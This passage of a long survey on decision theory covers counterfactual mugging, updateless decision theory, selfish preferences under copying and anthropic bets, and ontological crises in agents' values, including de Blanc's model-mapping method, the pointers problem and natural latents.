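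Dai objects that the other two designs are reflectively inconsistent, because an agent of either design would refuse to pay in a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov introduced the thought experiment in *Counterfactual Mugging* in March 2009. It involves Omega, a completely honest being that can predict what you would do in situations that never arise. The game works as follows:

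1. Omega tosses a fair coin before you know anything about the game.
2. If the coin lands heads, Omega predicts whether you would have paid it $100 if it had landed tails. If you would have paid, Omega gives you $10,000. Otherwise it gives you nothing.
3. If the coin lands tails, Omega explains the game and asks you for $100. Your answer has no further effects, and you will never meet Omega again.

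The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking you for $100. You will gain nothing by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if you refused, but it is too late to do that now.

One reader defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and that Omega had said, "I would have given you $10,000, but I predicted that you would refuse to pay." You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, the reader argued, and being that sort of person requires paying when Omega asks. Others replied that the game is over once the coin has landed. Another reader invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would *not* have paid Omega. With these sums, a policy of paying is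 better only if the chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega is below about one third. The value of a policy therefore depends on which situations you thought likely beforehand, though this doesn't show that you should refuse in Nesov's game, where you know whom you have met.

The perception-based agent refuses because, after learning that the coin landed tails, it gives the heads world a probability of zero. The agent with narrowing concern refuses because its counterpart in the heads world has not seen tails, so it no longer cares what that counterpart receives. An agent with a fixed description can still care about the described person in both worlds. It will pay if it also follows the policy that was best before the toss.

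Counterfactual mugging tests whether an agent should choose after taking its observations into account, and unselfish agents can fail it too. A man who would give all his winnings to famine relief will keep the $100 for famine relief if he considers only the tails world. The copying case is a better test of selfishness, because someone who cared equally about both copies would, before and after the copying, want the chooser to give. One reader suspected that by "selfish" Dai meant failing to consider a policy's value across all possibilities. The reply was that this failure was a proposed explanation of selfishness, not a definition of it.

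If people do have inconsistent selfish values, Dai saw several possible responses. They could freeze their present values by adopting a fixed function that favours the person they are now, as a machine with narrowing concern would choose to do. They could decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and reverse the changes. Someone who reversed all of them, back to the values they had before their first observation, would no longer be selfish. Or they could keep their inconsistent way of deciding because they value having one that is not too alien. Dai did not know which was right, and concluded that selfishness may raise as many philosophical difficulties as altruism.

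### Why updateless decision theory uses uncentered worlds

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai proposed a theory under which an agent pays in counterfactual mugging. The agent chooses the best overall policy, as judged before it observes anything. The *Timeline of decision theory* identifies this theory as the first version of what people later called updateless decision theory.

Dai describes the agent as a computer program, S, that receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data. The universe is also a program, and S is part of it. S has a list of programs that the universe might be and a utility function over how they might run. To choose an output for X, it works out how each possible output would affect all these programs, including those in which it never receives X. In counterfactual mugging, the request for money and Omega's prediction both depend on what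 S does when it learns that the coin landed tails. If S outputs "pay", it loses $100 if the coin lands tails and gains $10,000 if it lands heads.

*SUDT*, a simplified version of the theory, makes the role of worlds clearer. *SUDT* starts with a set of possible worlds, whose probabilities never change, and a set of situations in which the agent might have to act. A policy π assigns an action to every situation. If o(w, π) is the outcome of following π in world w, the agent should choose the policy with the highest value of:

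Σ P(w) · U(o(w, π))

The agent can still learn from experience, because a policy can prescribe different actions in different situations. Dai gives the example of an urn of five red and five white balls, from which someone draws one ball at a time. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the ball will be red, and it is scored on accuracy. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls remaining, so the agent says 1/2 before the first draw, and 4/9 before the second if the first ball was red. It behaves as if it were updating its probabilities, although it is only following a policy.

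The formula requires one number for each outcome of a policy in a world. A centered utility function cannot supply it, because an agent that has not yet observed anything cannot tell which position is its own. Updateless decision theory therefore uses utility functions over uncentered worlds. Such a function may favour a particular person, but it will favour the same person whoever uses it. A participant in the discussion of *SUDT* concluded that the theory is "incompatible with selfishness". If a machine copied an updateless agent, the two copies would agree about how much copy 1 matters relative to copy 2, whereas each copy of an ordinary selfish human would care more about itself.

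Another participant tried to account for selfishness by distinguishing outcomes in worlds the agent inhabits from outcomes in worlds it does not. An agent that cares only about outcomes in worlds it inhabits will refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, even if it follows the updateless formula. The reply was that an agent can have any values under the theory, but that these preferences seem to be ordinary updating expressed as values. In counterfactual mugging, ignoring a world because you are not in it has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. The two differ when a decision affects whether the agent will exist, because the agent then needs a utility for worlds without it, and updating does not provide one.

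Updateless decision theory is attractive because an agent who follows it has less reason to change. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time, and applies them to several versions of the theory.

A different approach is to change the agent's beliefs about where it is. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether this could lead agents who consider only the causal effects of their actions to follow the policy that was best in advance. In counterfactual mugging, for example, you might suspect that you are a simulation Omega is running to predict your choice. If you are, paying would cause Omega to give $10,000 to the real you. But a selfish simulation would have no reason to pay, because somebody else would receive the money.

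### Adding up the candidates

There is a proposal for converting selfish preferences into a form that updateless decision theory can use. Begin with a centered utility function u, and let the candidates in a world be all the individuals in it who might be the agent. The new utility of the world is the sum of the old utilities of their positions:

U′(w) = Σ u(w, x), adding over every candidate x in w

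For Carla, a world in which the chooser keeps has value 1 + 0 = 1, and one in which she gives has value 0 + 2 = 2. Both copies can use U′, and the chooser maximizes it by giving. U′ also matches Carla's preferences before the copying, because the values she then assigned to the two choices, 0.5 and 1, are half of these sums, so she would have been glad to adopt it.

One proposal raised in a discussion with Dai was that a selfish person who had failed to bind herself in advance, and was now in an unfortunate situation, could still adopt an uncentered utility function that counted only the copies of her in that situation. Dai saw nothing wrong with the reasoning, but he replied that she would then be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, so she might reasonably want to think for much longer before committing. In the meantime, updateless decision theory would not fit her values. Without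 technology for modifying herself, she probably couldn't make the commitment binding anyway.

Dai's point also applies to the sum. The chooser who follows U′ gives up a pleasure she would have felt so that another woman can feel a greater one. She may be glad to do this after the conversion, but she would then be acting as if she were impartial between herself and her copies. The conversion explains why an egoist might want in advance to stop being one, but it does not represent what an egoist wants.

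Even its proposer claimed only that it works in many simple worlds. It can fail in more complicated ones, where a function over worlds may be unable to distinguish two agents who will make different decisions. It is also unclear why the candidates' utilities should be added and not averaged. The choice makes no difference in Carla's case, because there are two women whatever happens, but it matters when the number of candidates is uncertain.

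### How much should a selfish person pay for a ticket?

*Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, by a writer called Beluga, turns an example of Nick Bostrom's into a decision problem. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads or two if it lands tails. Each person wakes up in an identical cell, unable to tell whether anyone else exists, and may buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. Utility is proportional to money, and people in the same situation make the same choice. What is the most each person should pay for the ticket?

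Let the price be x. A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, counts one loss of x if the coin landed heads and two gains of 1 − x if it landed tails:

0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

This is positive when x is less than 2/3. An average utilitarian divides the total by the number of people, so the two gains count as one:

0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x) = 0.5 − x

The highest price is now 1/2. (If the world also contained many bystanders whose welfare the average utilitarian took into account, the price would rise towards 2/3.)

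Philosophers disagree about the probability that the coin landed tails, which one might expect to be the right price for a selfish person. Some hold that you learn nothing about the coin by waking up, so the probability remains 1/2. Others hold that you are more likely to find yourself in a world with more people like you, so the probability is 2/3. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, tries to avoid this dispute by using only each agent's preferences and the probabilities that an outsider would give to the worlds.

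Armstrong first argued that a selfish person should pay up to 1/2, because in any world where she exists, she receives the same amount as the average person. Beluga argued for 2/3 by imagining two cells, each occupied by a gnome since before the coin toss. If a person appears in a gnome's cell, the gnome adopts her goals and advises her. A person is certain to appear in a given cell if the coin lands tails, and has a 1/2 chance of appearing there if it lands heads. A gnome that sees a person should therefore give tails a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3 and advise her to pay up to that amount. The gnome existed all along, so this is an ordinary use of evidence, and Beluga saw no reason for a selfish person to reject the advice.

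However, the same method seems to give the wrong answers for utilitarians. A gnome that adopted a total utilitarian's goals on seeing her would recommend paying up to 4/5, and one that adopted an average utilitarian's goals would recommend 2/3. Beluga and a commenter traced the error to the gnome in the empty cell. A utilitarian cares about the person in the other cell whether or not she exists, so a gnome that shares her goals must count that person's loss even when its own cell is empty. Correcting this returns the prices to 2/3 for the total utilitarian and 1/2 for the average utilitarian. If a selfish person is indifferent to worlds where she does not exist, her gnome has nothing to count when its cell is empty, so its advice of 2/3 stands.

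But whether she should be indifferent to those worlds depends on which of two kinds of selfishness she has, a distinction Armstrong makes in the 2017 version of the paper. He calls the possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. The table shows what each world is worth to Beauty.

| World | Probability | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
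| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A physically selfish Beauty cares about one particular body. If only Snow White exists, Beauty doesn't count Snow White's loss as her own, so heads costs her less and she will pay more for the ticket. A psychologically selfish Beauty counts that loss in full, because she cares about whoever has her mind, and in this case that is Snow White.

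Beluga came to a similar view while defending the other side for the sake of argument. An egoist might refuse to identify with someone who would have been in her cell if the coin had landed differently, because the two share no past. She might still pay Omega in counterfactual mugging, because she does share a past with the person who would have received the $10,000.

Averaging over the people who might be oneself faces a strong objection, however. Suppose that experimenters toss a coin, tell 99 out of 100 people how it landed, and tell the remaining person the opposite. You hear "heads". It seems obvious that you should pay up to $0.99 for a ticket that is worth $1 if the coin landed heads. But if the price is x and you average over the people who hear "heads", the gain of 1 − x in the heads world and the loss of x in the tails world each count once, although 99 people receive the gain and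 only one bears the loss. You will then pay no more than $0.50, ignoring good evidence about the coin merely because someone in each world hears "heads".

Adding up the candidates gives the right answer. The heads world contributes 99 gains and the tails world contributes one loss, so the highest price is $0.99. Physical selfishness gives the same answer, because any particular person is 99 times as likely to hear "heads" if the coin landed heads. This supports using the sum rather than the average, which gives a price of 2/3 in the original example. But someone who reasons this way may have to bet at extreme odds that the universe contains an enormous number of people, even without astronomical evidence. Beluga acknowledged this objection but did not find it very strong.

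To determine what a selfish person should pay, we therefore also have to know which possible people she counts as herself. A centered utility function does not specify this, because it gives no way to weigh a world with two candidates against a world with one. Armstrong thinks we should infer a concept of identity from an agent's preferences, not the other way round. He also believes selfishness is an unstable concept, because agents who could change their definition of it would have a reason to do so.

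### Indexical uncertainty and the axiom of independence

Two years before his essay on selfishness, Dai had suggested that uncertainty about one's position might undermine expected utility theory itself. His target in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) was one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It says that for any outcomes A, B and C and any probability p, you prefer A to B if and only if you prefer

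pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C

Here pA + (1 − p)C is a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The idea is that only one outcome will happen, so your preference between A and B should not depend on what you would have received instead. Dai worried that this reasoning fails when p is the probability of being in a certain position. If you are unsure which of two people you are, both exist, and what happens to one can affect how much you care about what happens to the other.

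In Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives you vaccine A if you are the original and vaccine B if you are the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works. You will both press the same button, so you should press C.

To see the apparent conflict with the axiom, suppose that exactly one vaccine works and that each is equally likely to be the one. You have no reason to prefer "I receive vaccine A" to "I receive vaccine B". The axiom implies that if you are indifferent between two outcomes, you should also be indifferent between either of them and an even gamble between them. Button C seems to offer such a gamble, because you are equally likely to be the original or the copy. Yet C guarantees that one of you will be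 protected, while A and B each leave a 1/2 chance that neither of you will be.

The example does not refute the axiom, because "I receive vaccine A" leaves out what the other person receives, which you also care about. You could both receive A, both receive B, or receive one each. You prefer the last result, and button C guarantees it. Once we describe the results this way, C is not a gamble between the other two, so preferring it does not violate the axiom. A reply in the discussion made much the same point by proposing that agents compare whole strategies, covering everyone in the same situation, instead of single actions.

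Dai anticipated part of this, noting that if an outcome includes what happens to everyone, it is the same for the original and the copy, so the probability of being one or the other plays no role in the decision. That is true of this example, where you want at least one person protected and don't mind who. If you cared more about your own protection, the outcome would also have to specify which person was you, and the probability would matter again. Centered worlds can supply this information. Dai's example does rule out the shortcut of assigning a utility to what happens at each position separately and averaging the results.

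Armstrong points out that agents who violate the axiom tend to change their preferences as a gamble unfolds, which lets others exploit them. Carla's problem is different, because her preferences can satisfy the axiom at every moment and still be inconsistent over time.

### Is inconsistency over time a defect?

We usually expect a rational person to carry out her plans unless she learns that they were mistaken. The chooser abandons Carla's plan without learning that it was mistaken. But one could argue that the chooser and the Carla who existed before the copying want different things. It isn't irrational for two strangers to disagree about who should receive some money, and perhaps it is no more irrational for the chooser to disagree with the earlier Carla.

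Armstrong makes an exception of this kind in his own theory. He assumes that agents can commit to future decisions unless their future copies will have different preferences. He counts selfish copies as having different preferences, even though the copies would describe their preferences in the same words. He compares them to nationalists in two countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but disagree about who should win a war.

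Carla's preferences conflict because of what she cares about, and she need not be making a mistake about probability. Schwarz and Christopher Meacham independently proposed a rule for updating beliefs about one's own position. Schwarz showed that, under the usual idealised conditions, agents who follow this rule, and only those agents, are immune to any series of bets that would guarantee them a loss over time. Self-locating beliefs can therefore be consistent over time in the way that matters for betting.

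The best argument that the conflict is nevertheless a defect uses cases in which it leaves every version of the agent worse off. Suppose Omega instead asks you for $100 however the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid after the opposite result. Someone who cares what would have happened to her in the other world pays and ends up with $9,900 either way, while someone who doesn't care refuses and gets nothing.

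We can change the copying case in a similar way by giving both women the choice. Each receives 1 unit if both keep and 2 if both give. A selfish woman may then have a reason to give, because she can expect her duplicate to do whatever she does. Whether she should treat this as a reason depends on whether she may consider what her choice indicates about her duplicate's choice, or only what her own choice causes. In the original case, the chooser has no such reason, because the other woman makes no choice and nothing the chooser does will bring her the other woman's pleasure.

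These cases give Carla a good reason to change her preferences before the copying, if she can. For the same reason, a machine that could rewrite itself might not stay selfish for long. The discussion of *SUDT* mentions that it might stay selfish anyway if it found a way for copies with conflicting preferences to cooperate, or if it valued being selfish for its own sake.

But a reason to have different preferences is not a reason to act against the preferences one has. If Carla did not change herself in time, the chooser can say that no one made a binding commitment and that she prefers keeping to giving. Dai accepted that he had no reply to a similar defence unless someone could show that such selfish values are mistaken. If the chooser also cares about honouring the plans she made before the copying, she has a reason to give, but an egoist can lack that further preference without contradiction.

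## What becomes of preferences when the agent's account of the world changes?

Anna did not know which of four worlds was actual, and Carla did not know which of two women she would be, but both could list the possibilities and give each a number. Someone who changes her mind about what the world consists of may no longer have such a list.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function calculates the temperature from the movement of atoms. Suppose the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its new model may not include atoms at all, which would leave its utility function without an input. The agent would then be in an ontological crisis, because its preferences are stated in an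 ontology it has given up, and it cannot plan until it restates them.

Anna faces ordinary uncertainty, so her letter changes the probabilities of her four worlds but not their utilities. In an ontological crisis, the agent faces possibilities that were never on its list. It may be certain which of them is actual and still not have a utility for it.

Reductive utility seems especially exposed to such crises, because it relies on detectors for beauty, consciousness and whatever else the agent values. A beauty-detector that takes the positions of quarks as its input will not work on vibrating strings, so one change in physics could disable every detector at once. Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the theory of rational agents, made this objection in a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. If the utility function assigns numbers to the universes that our best physics allows,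 she wrote, the agent must somehow change what the function applies to whenever its physics improves. She thought it more natural to state preferences in terms of high-level things such as human welfare or paperclips. (She doubted, however, that solving the problem required giving up utility functions.)

Stating preferences this way helps only if the agent can still find those high-level things in the world that its new physics describes.

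### A map between two models

Defining utility over perceptions would avoid the problem, since the agent can have the same perceptions whatever it believes causes them. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for those effects that the agent may learn to manipulate. He proposes translating the utility function instead.

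De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of states. At each step, the agent acts and the world moves to a new state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. The agent never sees the new state itself, but it receives a perception, and a matrix A gives the probability of each perception in each state. The old model, O₀, and the new model, O₁, can have different states, but they must have the same actions and perceptions. De Blanc assumes that the agent's body fixes these.

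The translation has four steps:

1. Take a map φ from the new model to the old one. It turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states.
2. Take another map, φ⁻¹, from the old model to the new one. Despite its name, it need not exactly reverse φ.
3. Adjust both maps until each model can imitate the other as closely as possible.
4. Give each new state s the average utility of the old states r that φ matches it with, weighted by probability: U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U₀(r).

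To test how well the old model imitates the new one, start with a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the prediction back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should be true in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar perceptions. De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation to the other. The best maps minimise this total, in which the sums cover all the actions:

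Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The method deliberately ignores the states' names and uses only the structure of the models. If the two models have the same structure, φ should match them up exactly. The reasoning is that both model the same reality, so both should resemble it and therefore each other.

### The corridor

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, but stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

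Intuitively, the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that it might conceivably stop one square short, since the corridor is longer than it expected. His program started from random maps and made small improvements until it could find no more. Different runs gave different answers, and the table shows the best of ten. The last column shows what would happen to a different agent that wanted to stand in the second square from the left.

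| New square | Matching old squares | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original agent goes to the right end, as it should. The other agent now gives the middle square about half the value of its goal, although it never had a preference about such a square. De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends, but translating the middle square into the old model and back returns to it with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to land on either of its neighbours.

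The corridor is also an easy case for a method meant to help agents that care about more than their perceptions. The agent can see when it has reached the right end, so a utility function that depended only on its perceptions would have given the same answer without any map.

### Where the map fails

Suppose an agent wants there to be ducks in a pond that it will never see and cannot affect. Its old and new models both have two states, "ducks" and "no ducks", and nothing the agent does or perceives depends on which is actual. Matching "ducks" in the old model with "ducks" in the new one gives a mismatch of zero, but so does matching it with "no ducks", because the two states behave in exactly the same way. The states' names would settle the matter, but the method ignores them, so it does not determine whether the agent should go on wanting ducks or start wanting them gone.

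The method can also find a perfect match for something that does not exist. Suppose Edith believes in a ghost that is content when she lights the fire and restless when she lets it go out. She believes the house is quiet when the ghost is content and creaks when it is restless. She gives its contentment a utility of 10 and its restlessness 0. Then she learns that there is no ghost, and that the house creaks because the pipes get cold. The pipes' temperature responds to the fire and affects the noise exactly as she thought the ghost's moods did, so the mismatch is zero when "warm" maps to "content". The method therefore gives warm pipes a utility of 10. But Edith wanted the ghost to be content, and she has no reason to care about the pipes for their own sake.

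The method still produces an answer when nothing in the new model behaves like the ghost. Suppose Edith learns instead that the house creaks at random, half the time, whatever she does. Her new model needs only one state. The best map matches it equally with "content" and "restless", which gives it a utility of 5. The mismatch is now 6 bits, which is a warning that the match is poor, but the method has no rule for deciding when a match is poor enough that the agent should conclude its preference has no translation.

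In other cases, there is no best map. If the new model allows a perception that the old model ruled out, every map has an infinite mismatch. This is awkward because observing something that a model rules out is a good reason to give up that model.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. He left open what to do when the agent's sensors change or when the models divide time into different steps. He hoped others would find something better and suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values.

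### When the self is missing

*Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Wei Dai, 2012) describes a hypothetical robot that collects spare change around a house. The robot's model of the world contains everyday objects with shapes and colours, and its utility function applies to these objects. When a prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, the utility function cannot handle the new kind of input, and the robot crashes.

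Dai thinks people's models are like the robot's original one. We treat ourselves, other people and inanimate matter as basic kinds of thing, and pain as a label attached to a person. A human can be selfish simply by treating the object labelled "SELF" differently from the others, but a description of particles has no such label.

Suppose Dora wants to be free of pain tomorrow. In her everyday model, a single object called SELF exists tonight and will exist in the morning. Her utility is 10 if it wakes up comfortable and 0 if it wakes up in pain. Tonight a clinic will move all her memories into a new body and leave the old body with someone else's. In the morning, one of the two people will have a toothache. Dora can learn where every atom will go and which brain will contain which memories, and still not know which person will be SELF. A centered world marks who she is tonight, but it determines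 who she will be tomorrow only if we have already decided what makes someone the same person over time.

| What Dora takes SELF to be | Utility if the old body has toothache | Utility if the new body has toothache |
|---|---|---|
| The person with her old body | 0 | 10 |
| The person with her memories | 10 | 0 |
| Both, counted equally | 5 | 5 |
| Nobody | undefined | undefined |

On an ordinary night, the first three translations agree, because the person who wakes up in Dora's body also has her memories. All three therefore fit every choice she has made so far. When Carla was about to be copied, what she should do depended on which people she counted as herself. Dora's case suggests that someone might have no answer to that question because their everyday model worked without one.

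De Blanc's method can't settle Dora's choice either, because it assumes that the agent has the same senses before and after the change, and Dora doesn't know whose eyes and ears she will have.

### Do people need a translation?

One reader of *Ontological Crisis in Humans* said that learning that apples are made of atoms had not made them harder to eat. According to Dai, people avoid the crisis by keeping their old ontology and values and adding rules about when to use the new physics. He thinks this is rather clever because it spares them from deciding which patterns of particles are pains or selves. But he doubts that it would work in a future where people had vast numbers of copies or merged into group minds. Another reader gave the example of someone who wants to weigh everybody's views equally and would have to decide how much weight to give a person who had made many copies of himself.

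When someone asked for a current moral problem of this kind, the discussion turned to when a fetus becomes able to feel pain, and whether animals can. These are partly scientific questions, but a complete description of an animal's nervous system might still leave people unsure whether anything in it counted as the kind of pain they wanted to prevent.

A more optimistic reply was that our everyday preferences are already about the physical world. The world produces a person's model of it, and the model produces her judgement of how good things are. Combining these two processes gives a single process from the world to a judgement, whatever the world consists of.

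This shows that no change in physics could make people's judgements vanish, but it does not give us the right utility function. A world in which Anna's friend dies and the clerk sends good news produces a model in which her friend is well. The combined process would then return a favourable judgement, but Anna gives that world a utility of only 2. To avoid this, we would have to say which judgements rest on mistakes, which requires knowing what in the world her idea of her friend's recovery refers to. The process also does not help Dora if she has no settled judgement about who she will be, or if her judgement depends on how the clinic describes the procedure.

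Some crises seem worse than others. The LessWrong wiki entry *Ontological Crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear example of a crisis. Dai thinks it is a mild one, if it is one at all, because the former believer's world still contains herself, other people and matter. A reader thought it was harder to lose something altogether than to learn that it wasn't fundamental. Physicists can calculate temperature from facts about particles, even though it isn't fundamental in particle physics, but they have nothing from which to calculate the mood of Edith's ghost. People disagree about whether the self is more like temperature or more like the ghost.

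Dai thought our values might have no acceptable translation. Many people dislike arbitrariness in morality, so they would want a translation to follow from some principle, but evolution may have put our everyday models together too haphazardly for any principle to fit. One reader objected that the problem has too many solutions, not too few. Both descriptions apply to Dora, since several translations fit everything she has valued in the past and she may find no principle for choosing among them. She could still ask *why* she cared about her future self. If she mainly wanted to finish the projects she remembers starting, that would favour the person with her memories. But if she had no further reason for caring about herself, the question wouldn't help.

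### The pointers problem

John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that most of what people value consists of latent variables. These are quantities in a model that explain observations but that nobody observes directly. In Anna's table, the news is observable and her friend's recovery is latent.

This makes it unclear what the inputs to a utility function are. They cannot be complete physical states of the world, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. They cannot be the person's estimates either, because she wants her friend to recover, not merely to seem to. Yet if they are variables in her model, they may correspond to nothing outside it. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to *be* happy, when there may be no fact about whether they are.

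To an agent, a latent variable in its model feels like a pointer to a real thing. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, a model's latent variables correspond to, and what that correspondence would be. Wentworth poses the problem for an agent that follows standard decision theory and stands outside the world it models, so the problem does not depend on the agent being embedded in that world.

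He is mainly interested in machines that try to help people. Suppose a machine shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. Some of these worlds contain a genocide in an obscure country, but she notices it only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The machine might conclude that she wants genocides to stay out of the news. It should act on her values rather than her estimates. But if it uses her model of the world to do this, it may make bad predictions, and if it uses a better model, her values may have no defined inputs.

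When an agent replaces a model that predicts badly with one that predicts well, its preferences are still defined in terms of the old model, and the new one doesn't determine what they refer to. A review of *The Pointers Problem* notes that the pointers problem is similar to this problem of de Blanc's, with a person's model and a machine's model in place of one agent's old and new models.

Wentworth sees some reason for optimism. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree tells you something about others. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could discover this, so the human concept of a tree probably corresponds to something real.

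### Which concepts are sure to translate?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a theorem. Alice and Bob have different models that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, such as two distant regions of a gas. Each uses a latent variable to explain the connection between the parts. When can Alice be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses? The answer is that hers must meet two conditions:

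- **Mediation.** Once you know the variable, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy.** You can work out the variable from either part alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. You can determine it from any sizeable region, and once you know it, the detailed state of one region gives you almost no information about the state of another.

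In outline, the proof is that Bob's variable must contain any information the two parts share, because it explains the whole connection between them. Alice could work out her variable from either part, so it is shared information and Bob's variable determines it. The redundancy condition is also necessary. Bob could use a complete description of either part as his variable, since this trivially accounts for that part's connection with the other. Alice's variable is therefore guaranteed to be a function of his only if she could work it out from each part alone, as the condition requires.

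The result also holds approximately. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records whether heads or tails was more common in each. The majority is usually the same in both, and knowing all the flips in one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other. The coin's bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

The theorem is about concepts, but it also implies that an agent can keep its utility function when its model changes, if its utility depends only on a variable that meets both conditions. The agent can calculate that variable in the new model. De Blanc's temperature-controlling agent could keep its goal after learning quantum physics if the new theory agreed with the old one about two regions of the gas and explained the connection between them.

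Many valued things will not qualify. Wentworth and Lorell point out that variables of this kind do not always exist. A friend's survival shows in both his pulse and his breathing, but a feeling he never expressed may leave no such traces. The redundancy condition fails in Dora's case. On ordinary mornings, you could identify her from either her body or her memories, but after the visit to the clinic, you would get a different answer depending on which you used.

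Even when the theorem's conditions are met, it does not settle whether Edith should go on caring about the ghost's mood once she stops believing in the ghost. Suppose her house always creaks upstairs and downstairs at the same time, so that the ghost's mood explains the connection and she could work out the mood from the noise on either floor. The theorem then guarantees only that anyone who explains the creaks by the temperature of the pipes can calculate what she used to call the ghost's mood.

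Lang and Forré (2025) deal with values more directly in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They assume that a person judges a course of events by its features, and that its value is the sum of the feature amounts, each weighted by how much she likes that feature. In one of their examples, a child rates stories with weights of −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons.

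Suppose a new ontology has features for monsters and darkness but none for scariness, and in every story the amount of scariness equals twice the amount of monsters plus the amount of darkness. The child's weight of 1 on scariness then becomes a weight of 2 on monsters and 1 on darkness, which together add as much to each story's value as scariness did. Whenever every old feature is a weighted sum of new ones, we can convert the old weights in the same way without changing the value of any course of events.

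The aim is to let an AI system learn a person's values from her feedback without knowing her exact ontology. This works only if the translation also reproduces her beliefs about what she is seeing and her feedback is varied enough to determine the weights. If she never notices a security flaw in the code she rates, her ratings are compatible with values that reward such flaws.

The method assumes that both ontologies describe a common set of possible courses of events, and that each course of events has a definite amount of every feature. These assumptions may be reasonable when a person and a machine are discussing the same stories. An agent in an ontological crisis has no such common set. If it knew which old worlds its new worlds corresponded to, it could simply copy the old utilities to the new worlds.

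### Preparing for every ontology in advance

Perhaps the agent could avoid a crisis by never being certain of its ontology. De Blanc expected that, in practice, an agent would begin with probabilities for many ontologies. Its programmer would write a utility function for one of them, and the method would translate that function into the others before anyone switched the agent on.

Suppose the agent in the corridor starts at the left end and must decide in advance how many steps to take to the right. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to the corridor having four squares and 0.2 to it having five. Three steps would take it to the right end only if there are four squares, so the expected utility of that plan is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Four steps would take it to the right end in either case, so the expected utility of that plan is 1. The agent's uncertainty about what the worlds are has become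 ordinary uncertainty about which world is actual, and it already has a utility for every square in both corridors, so discovering the fifth square later will not cause a crisis.

The review of *The Pointers Problem* similarly recommends thinking of a learning agent's beliefs as covering many hypotheses, including ones it will later prefer to its present view, rather than as one fixed model. This makes it less mysterious how the agent's values could depend on a mistaken model. But the review adds that we still have to explain how to define utility so that it applies to every hypothesis.

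Starting with many ontologies therefore changes when the translation takes place, but someone still has to find a translation. A method that gives warm pipes the value of a contented ghost will make that mistake whether it is applied before or after the agent is switched on. The agent will also be unprepared for any ontology that its designers left out. People who lived before quantum physics, for example, had never thought of it, so they had not assigned it even a low probability.

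De Blanc also suggests giving the agent a single model and assigning utilities to only some of its states, leaving the agent to extend those utilities to the rest. The agent would start with preferences about familiar cases and would need a way to judge unfamiliar ones, much as Dora has to before she goes to the clinic.

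## Where do the agent's own choices belong in the model?

Dora can choose whether to go to the clinic, but a complete description of her world would have to include whether she goes, just as it includes the position of every atom. The best-known formal theory of choice, from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), avoids this problem by keeping the agent's choices out of the part of the model that describes the world.

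### Savage's framework

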